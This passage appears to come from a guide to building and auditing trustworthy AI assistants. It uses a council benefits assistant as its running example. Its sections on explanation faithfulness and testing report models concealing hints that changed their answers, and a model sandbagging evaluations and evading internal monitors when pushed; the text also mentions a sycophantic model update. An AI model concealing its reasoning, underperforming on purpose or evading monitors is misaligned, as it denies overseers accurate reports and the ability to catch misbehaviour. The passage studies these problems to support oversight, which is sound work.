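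To test whether such scores are faithful, an engineer can delete the highest-scoring words and check whether the probability of the answer drops more than it does after deleting the same number of random words. The test is imperfect because missing words may disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Both techniques suit a program that outputs a single category better than an assistant that writes paragraphs. With paragraphs, someone has to choose which part of the answer to explain, and a rented service may not provide the probabilities. Exact SHAP scores also quickly become impractical to compute. Twenty words have over a million possible combinations, so the software has to estimate the scores from a sample.

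A contextual explanation adds relevant background to scores like these. If the landlord mattered most, for instance, the assistant could show the rule on renting from relatives beside the score. This background makes the explanation more useful to a case worker, but it also makes a wrong score more convincing.

### Which passage mattered

RAG-Ex, which Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same idea to retrieval. It removes or alters pieces of the text supplied to the model, runs the model again and measures how much the answer changes. The explanation consists of the pieces whose removal or alteration changes the answer most. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the benefits firm could use it with a rented model.

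With five retrieved passages, removing each in turn takes five extra runs. If the answer changes only when the third passage is missing, that passage mattered. However, if two passages state the same earnings limit, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear unimportant unless the firm removes them together. The firm should also run the unaltered request several times, because some answers will change by chance.

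If a model bases its answer on last year's regulation, a faithful explanation includes that regulation, and a case worker who sees the date can discard the answer.

### The model's own account

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it gave an answer. The model generates the explanation like any other text, with the answer to be justified now included in its input. Because the explanation is written after the answer, it cannot have caused the answer. It may still describe the cause correctly, but nothing in the process ensures that.

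The firm can test such an explanation by changing the stated reason. Suppose the assistant says that a claimant cannot get support because she rents from her mother. The tester replaces the mother with an unrelated landlord and asks again. If the answer changes to "yes", the reason probably mattered. If it stays "no", the explanation is suspect, though a second reason might also be enough to make the claimant ineligible, in which case the tester would have to change both.

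### Reasoning written before the answer

In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer.

Reasoning step by step sometimes clearly improves a model's answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking two DeepSeek models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, the model without extended reasoning answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

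Reasoning that helps on one question can be decoration on another. Researchers have several ways of checking:

- They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the written steps.
- They ask contradictory questions, such as whether limit A is higher than limit B and whether B is higher than A. A model that argues for "yes" both times is fitting its reasons to its answer.
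- They plant a hint in the question, see whether the model switches to the hinted answer, and look for the hint in its reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints. Models trained to reason did so less often than others, but still did so sometimes. All these tests compare one output with another, so they measure whether a model is consistent rather than what happens inside it, a weakness that Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out in work cited by *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

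### Hints that models use without mentioning

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran the best-known hint tests, giving models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, such as an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor or an answer key left in the question's data. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

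Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The measure is

faithfulness = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

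On average, models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of the hints, with a range from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Models acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints that came from "unauthorized access" to the answers, but only 54 per cent of those that gave a professor's opinion and 36 per cent of those that reminded the model of an answer it had supposedly given earlier. The last two kinds are closest to office use, where a case worker may suggest an answer in her question or ask the assistant to confirm what it told her yesterday.

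These percentages depend heavily on who judges the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, then tried a second method that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. The second method gave an average of 82.6 per cent and ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while Sonnet ranked it seventh. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 74.8 and 94.8 per cent, while Anthropic reported 39. Chua and Evans (2025) used a different set of cues in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and got 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. The published results for R1 range from 39 to 95 per cent, so a buyer shouldn't treat any one of them as a property of the model. The large difference Chua and Evans found between two models under the same conditions is better evidence.

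Anthropic later stated in its reports on new models that hint tests no longer worked because recent models had largely stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this, based on an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All ten Claude models in the test still followed hints, as did twenty other models, though the newer Claude models did so less often, especially when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

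The Redwood experiment also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. The faithfulness rate was close to the original when an older Claude model was the judge, but much higher when a newer one judged the same reasoning. An AI system ran the experiments to a human's design, and the human author thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

The text users can read often reveals less than the model's full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they know, but brevity may explain much of it, because the prompts asked them only to select an answer. Either way, a case worker who sees only the final answer may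 not learn what influenced it. The benefits firm cannot always check the full reasoning either, because the GPT and Gemini models in the Redwood experiment and the newest Claude models supply only a summary of it.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

A model's written reasoning can be useful for oversight even if it is incomplete. For example, if a model writes "I'll skip the check" before skipping a check, a monitor can catch it. Monitorability is how easily a person or program can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

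OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra's model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

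Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if a monitor that reads reasoning raised the flags, Astra may have received fewer partly because its reasoning reveals less.

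Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

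### Why a bad explanation can raise trust

Suppose a case worker asks, "She rents from her brother, so she can't claim, right?" The assistant agrees because the case worker suggested the answer, but it cites a real rule about relatives as its reason. The case worker looks up the rule, finds that it exists and becomes more confident, even though the rule wasn't why the assistant agreed. If the assistant had given its actual reason, she would have known to ask again without suggesting an answer.

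*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Developers who remove such contradictions from a model's explanations therefore also remove a useful warning to readers.

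Persuasive explanations can waste time if they make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right. Without explanations, case workers act on 70 per cent of the answers without checking, whether right or wrong, so they act on 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they act on 90 per cent without checking, or 81 right and 9 wrong. They trust the assistant more, but it is no more accurate. If a lookup takes five minutes and correcting an error takes four hours, as assumed earlier, the 20 extra unchecked answers save 100 minutes, but the 2 extra errors take 480 minutes to correct.

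To test whether an explanation helps, the firm should compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days forecast to have a 70 per cent chance of rain.

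Suppose the benefits assistant gives a confidence figure with each of 100 answers, and a specialist then checks them all.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The assistant is overconfident by 5 points in the first row and 10 in the second, and exactly calibrated in the third. Weighting each gap by its row's share of the answers gives an average of 6 points (0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

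Calibration alone does not make confidence figures useful. The assistant was right 68 times in all, so attaching "68 per cent" to every answer would have given it a calibration error of zero, but the case worker would not have known which answers to check. The figures in the table are less well calibrated but more useful, because they are higher for the answers that are more often right.

A builder can get a confidence figure from the probabilities of the model's tokens, if the service reveals them, or by asking the model to state one. The builder can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. None of these methods is reliable until someone has compared its results with checked answers, as in the table. Answers can agree and still be wrong, since a model that has learned last year's limit may give it all five times it is asked.

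Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models state falsehoods confidently because developers train and grade them in ways that favour guessing.

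Their argument begins with pre-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. This prediction applies to a model trained to match its training text. Hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program could avoid all such errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know".

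The second part explains why the problem persists after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know may not stop it from guessing. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

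### Making abstention pay

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the instructions. Let p be the model's probability of being right and k the penalty for an error. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so

expected score from answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets k / (1 + k) equal to t, which gives

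k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

For example, two models might both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 6 right.

| Penalty for an error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
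|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 70 | 4 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the guesser first. Relying on the benefits assistant without checking its answers is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 48 is wrong. The matching confidence threshold is therefore 47/48, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 47 points, enough to cancel 47 right answers.

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring used in the established tests, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence compared with the leaderboards that developers compete on. An uncertain model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining, such as "some time in autumn" rather than an exact date.

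### Doubts about the remedy

The argument shows which behaviour a scoring rule rewards, but not how much hallucination would fall if the scoring rules of the major tests changed. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Preference training, like test scores, can encourage models to guess, because raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). A model could therefore keep guessing even if every leaderboard penalised guessing.

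Choosing t is also difficult. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which differs by task and user, and that agreeing on one would be impractical, so they want each question to state its threshold, even an arbitrary one. Training with a single fixed penalty has the same difficulty. The resulting model suits one balance between accuracy and coverage, and a firm that wanted a more cautious assistant would need a different model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a model to follow whatever target the request gives, and reports that this largely preserves the model's general ability.

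Another approach has the model state its confidence and leaves the decision to the builder's software, which withholds any answer below the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, counting each equally, and arrives at

reward = 2pc − p²

where p is now the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right expects 0.36 if it states 60 per cent and only 0.27 if it claims 90. Honesty about its confidence is the best policy.

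This formula equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested a reward of this kind. It reports that training models only on whether their answers are right can make them less calibrated and more prone to hallucinate on other subjects, and that adding the Brier score improved both accuracy and calibration. This experiment supports going further than changing leaderboard scoring and changing what training rewards. The benefits firm can at least set its own threshold and grade its own tests with a penalty.

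### How people read hedges

Calibration helps readers only if they understand the model's confidence in its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, after they had seen the answer and an explanation. With the explanations that models write by default, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

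The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore held useful information about their reliability that their usual wording did not convey.

The wording of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

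First-person wording may encourage people to treat the assistant as a colleague who feels doubt. The firm could instead test a more specific statement, such as "The regulations supplied do not cover tenancies between siblings", so that the case worker also knows what to look up.

A hedge on every answer would be as uninformative as the assistant that always gives 68 per cent, and case workers would probably learn to skip it. The firm could instead add a hedge only when its own checks show that answers of that kind fall below the threshold. It should keep the explanation short and test the wording with case workers, on a mixture of right and wrong answers, before the council uses it.

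## Testing before release and auditing afterwards

An assistant can fail even when each part has passed its own tests. For example, An and colleagues found that safe models given safe documents sometimes wrote harmful answers. The benefits firm therefore has to test the assembled product, and the council may want someone else to check the results.

### A procedure for testing

1. Turn each attribute into a failure that someone can count. "Reliable" might become "no answer contradicts the regulation in force on the date of the claim".
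2. Collect realistic cases. The best ones are questions that case workers have asked, with the personal details removed and the typing errors left in. Rare but serious cases need a separate set with its own result, because mixing them in would distort the overall failure rate.
3. Set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It is easy to decide afterwards that whatever score the product got is good enough.
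4. Test the exact version that will go live, and record the model, instructions, documents and settings.
5. Report the number of tests, the number of failures and the range of true failure rates that would fit them.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model, instructions, documents or guardrail, with some new questions each time.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend similar steps for companies that train large models. They advise developers to set limits on acceptable risk, check them at each major decision to proceed, and keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet, because risks left out of a test report are easy to forget.

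### Who can run which test

Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or if it has much more of both than others in the supply chain. For the benefits assistant, that divides the work roughly as follows.

| Attribute | Failure to count | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An answer contradicts the rule in force on the claim date | The firm, with the council's specialists |
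| Robustness | Rewording or misspelling a question changes the answer | The model developer for general questions, the firm for benefits questions |
| Safety | The assistant helps with a dangerous request | The model developer first, then the firm with its own documents loaded |
| Fairness | Identical cases with different names get different answers | The firm; only the council can compare outcomes for real claimants |
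| Privacy | The model recites personal details from its training text | The model developer, which has that text |
| Privacy | A case worker sees a file that she may not open | The firm and the council |
| Transparency | The log doesn't show which model and passages produced an answer | The firm |
| Accountability | A trial complaint fails to reach a named person within a week | The council |

The firm can try to make the model output private text, but the firm can't tell a memorised address from an invented one without the training data. The model developer has never seen the council's policy on tenancies between relatives, so it can't test whether the assistant follows that policy.

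### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm runs 300 tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99 per cent

So at 95 per cent confidence, the assistant could still fail on about 1 per cent of requests, or up to 100 in every 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. A few failures raise the limit quickly:

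| Failures in 300 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 157 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 208 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 347 |

A test with too few questions can also fail a good product. By the earlier estimate, case workers can skip checking only if fewer than one answer in 48 is wrong. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, the firm could ask 143 questions and allow no errors. But an assistant that gets 1 per cent of answers wrong, less than half the limit, would have only a 24 per cent chance of passing. With 1,000 questions, the firm could allow 13 errors, and the same assistant would have about an 87 per cent chance.

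A pass is weaker evidence when the firm has made repeated attempts. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the firm makes ten changes that don't help and tests each with new questions, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40 per cent. The report should therefore include every attempt.

The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions reworded ten times each, and the assistant gets all ten versions of each question right or all ten wrong, the firm in effect has only 30 tests. A clean result would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5 per cent.

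The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 5 per cent of real questions concern backdated claims, the test contains none, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. It will make 250 errors on those questions in every 10,000 requests, although the limit estimated from the clean test was 99. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How tests mislead

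A newer model may have trained on public test questions, such as those in CitizenQuery, so the firm also needs private ones. It should check its contract too, because the model developer could keep the questions the firm sends during testing and train on them.

Benchmarks can also mark correct answers as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix real software faults. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the original fix may therefore pass a flawed check that rejects another model's different but correct fix.

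A benefits specialist could make the same kind of mistake by marking answers against last year's limit. A second specialist should review every answer marked wrong and a sample of those marked right. If the firm uses an automated grader, it has to allow for the errors the grader misses. For example, if the grader misses one error in five, a clean result in 300 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

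A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities, among the risks developers should consider. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to, so a low score on such a test is now weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

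The firm can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by copying the format and wording of real requests. It can also compare the failure rate in testing with the rate in a checked sample of live answers. If the live rate is much higher, the firm should run some of the live questions through the test setup. If the failures disappear, either the model behaves differently in testing or the test setup differs from the live one. If they remain, the original test questions were too easy or covered the wrong subjects.

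### From broad benchmarks to narrower tests

Researchers once tried to measure trustworthiness with one large set of questions. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. TrustLLM (2024) compared 16 models on more than 30 datasets, grouped under six attributes. Both made it harder to treat a good score on one attribute as proof of the others. But their questions are public and old, and both benchmarks test a model without the documents, instructions and filters of a finished product.

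No single benchmark has replaced them. Researchers now tend to combine several tests of each failure, as Chen and colleagues did with their automated researchers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's RAG-Safety-Bench tests models with documents attached, which is closer to how the benefits assistant works.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing robustness with a combination of trick questions written by people, systematic alterations of ordinary questions, and jailbreaks. It advises developers to report results on the ordinary and altered questions side by side, since a single average would hide how much the alterations lower performance. Several of the benchmarks it suggests predate ChatGPT, so the combination is more useful than the particular questions. The survey, which covers over 300 references, also found that current evaluations poorly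 reflect the risks of real deployment. Builders should therefore use public benchmarks to shortlist models and their own test cases to decide whether to release a product.

### Monitoring after release

Testing continues after release because both the requests and the rules change. Jiang and colleagues recommend that organisations log attempts to plant instructions, track how often attacks succeed, and set procedures for escalating incidents and installing fixes.

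Complaints alone are a poor measure of how often the system fails, since a claimant who receives wrong advice may never find out. Someone has to check a random sample of answers. If the failure rate is 2 per cent, they must check 149 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A specialist who checks 50 answers a week would need three weeks, so it makes sense to check about 150 in the first few days after any change and fewer once the system is stable.

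Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it. The benefits firm should decide in advance which failures would make it go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It should also find out how long the model developer will keep that version available.

### What an audit adds

A company can do all of this and still hide a bad result, or never look for one. An audit adds four things to ordinary testing:

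- independence, so that the auditor doesn't gain from a favourable result;
- access to the product, its records and its staff, including the right to choose which answers to examine;
- a written standard, agreed before the audit starts;
- a published result that lets outsiders see what the auditor found.

Removing any of these weakens the others. An independent auditor who sees only the answers the firm selects can confirm little more than the firm's own account. Without a standard, two competent auditors could examine the same product and disagree about whether it passed.

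A published outside audit of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could have shown customers that expert testers had doubts about it. But an auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had followed its own release procedure might have found nothing wrong, because that procedure didn't test for sycophancy.

### Audit rules in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and send the redacted copy to the state. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that affect security, and the law does not explicitly give the state a right to the full version.

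The audit has a narrow scope. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control.

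The auditor checks whether the developer met its duties under this part of the law, including the duty to follow its own plan. The developer sets many of the plan's thresholds, so it could pass by carefully following a weak plan. The audit doesn't cover wrong answers about housing support.

California has instead regulated the auditors, through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The register is due to open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the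 previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limits and how to correct any deficiencies. In a voluntary higher tier, auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk receive a state credential.

Neither law requires developers to be audited. A separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. That is closer to what the council needs, because it concerns a particular kind of product and the people who use it.

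### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

At the federal level, audits are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The four layers do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

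The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, which means the auditors could start work before the standards exist. The companies will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

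Several proposals in Congress would make checks compulsory. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for independent audits and incident reports. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States*. Members of both parties sponsor such bills, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

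### The case for outside audits and the objections

Supporters of independent audits argue that companies have too much at stake to be the only judges of their own products. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the public cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts auditing with earlier laws' reliance on documents that developers write about themselves.

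Critics doubt that auditors will get enough access. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). This objection is strong for tests of weapons knowledge but much weaker for an audit of benefits advice, where the regulations are public. The Illinois Senate's version gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. But it lets the developer forbid copying and restrict note-taking, which could make it hard for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

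An auditor can't easily be independent when the company it audits pays the bill. The same version of the Illinois law forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns about this kind of capture, and about audits that mostly protect established companies from competition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she thinks outside testers need other tools to change how companies behave. Finding a serious fault does not make claimants safer if nobody has to fix it.

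The lack of standards is probably the hardest objection to answer. TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. His reply addresses whether auditors exist, but not what they should measure. Checking a developer against its own plan makes the auditor's job less subjective, but lets the developer write much of the standard.

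Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law. The head of a startup coalition called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026), but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audits.

On balance, outside audits are a useful check on a company's claims, as long as buyers don't treat them as proof of general trustworthiness. The council can require a more relevant audit in its contract with the firm. The auditor would draw a random sample of live answers, have benefits specialists compare them with the rules in force at the time, and inspect the logs behind any errors. The contract should set the acceptable error rate, require the firm to correct the problems the auditor finds, and allow the council to publish the report.

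### Whether a blockchain helps

An audit depends on honest records, and Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues list blockchain as a way of protecting them. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each new record and the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash. If the council and an auditor hold copies of the later hashes, the firm can't rewrite last month's log undetected. A blockchain spreads such copies among many parties and gives them a method for agreeing on each addition.

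The chain protects a record only after someone has made it. If the firm logs that the assistant used the current regulation when it actually used last year's, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't reveal an answer that the firm never logged. To catch either problem, an auditor needs a second source, such as the case workers' own copies of the answers.

The evidence for blockchain is also thin. *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution* (Naserameri and Rilling, 2026) reviews research on software engineering and highlights six recent studies that use blockchain to make AI-assisted work more trustworthy. Naserameri and Rilling conclude that blockchain ensures unalterable data, transparent models and accountability, but acknowledge that researchers have done little real-world testing. Of these benefits, only unalterable data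 follows from the technique itself. People can see how a model works only if someone records that information and lets them read it.

Permanent records can also conflict with privacy, because a claimant may have a right to have her details deleted. The firm should therefore put only hashes in the shared record and keep the text elsewhere. With only a council and an auditor to share it with, the firm has little need for a blockchain. It could send them both the latest hash every night, and either could later detect a change to the log.

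## Checking and feedback by users

An auditor checks a sample of answers afterwards, but a case worker can check an answer before it affects anyone. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues call this "human in the loop" and assign it to users, along with stakeholder feedback and a share of the labelling for RLHF. In the council's office, this means users check an answer before acting on it, report problems, and advise on the product's design.

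### What each task needs

| Task | Knowledge | Time | Power to refuse | Who must supply these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | The rules, or where to find them | Minutes per answer, often with the claimant waiting | To reject the answer or delay the decision | The council, through training and workloads; the firm, through links to the rules |
| Reporting a problem | Enough to notice that something is odd | Under a minute | To stop using the assistant for such questions until someone replies | The firm, through a report button and staff who investigate; the council, by protecting staff who complain |
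| Advising on design | Experience of handling claims, or of making them | Several paid hours, before the firm settles the design | To object to a feature and get a reasoned reply | The firm and the council, by inviting people early |

Users need the power to reject an assistant's answers, which is easy to overlook. If a case worker has to justify every answer she rejects but none that she accepts, she will probably accept them when the waiting room is full, because that is quicker. If her manager has already shortened interviews because the assistant saves time, the case worker has no time left to check its answers. The council can't fairly blame her for missing an error under those conditions.

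### When checking reduces errors

Suppose a case worker reviews 1,000 answers. She corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones but also overturns 2 per cent of the right ones.

| Wrong before review | Caught | Missed | Right answers overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Her review removes 30 errors in the first case and adds 8 in the second. She is equally skilled in both, but the better assistant gives her fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of those she catches, and o the share of right answers she overturns, then

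share wrong after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

This is lower than e only if

e > o / (o + c)

With her figures, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.62, or 3.2 per cent. If fewer than about 32 in 1,000 answers are wrong, her checking does more harm than good.

Checking also has to be worth the time. With the five-minute lookups and four-hour corrections assumed earlier, 1,000 checks take 83 hours, so the review must remove at least 21 errors to save more time than it takes. For that, more than 66 of the 1,000 answers must be wrong. The earlier threshold of one in 48 assumed that the check caught every error and never made a right answer wrong. Counting the claimant's loss would lower the threshold of 66, but not below 32.

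Checking only the riskiest answers can work much better than checking them all. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors fall among 150 answers about backdated claims and irregular earnings. If the case worker reviews only those, she catches 9 errors, misses 6 and changes about 3 correct answers to wrong ones. Including the 5 errors in the answers she doesn't review, about 14 answers end up wrong, compared with 28 if she reviews everything. The review takes 12.5 hours.

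### How well real reviewers do

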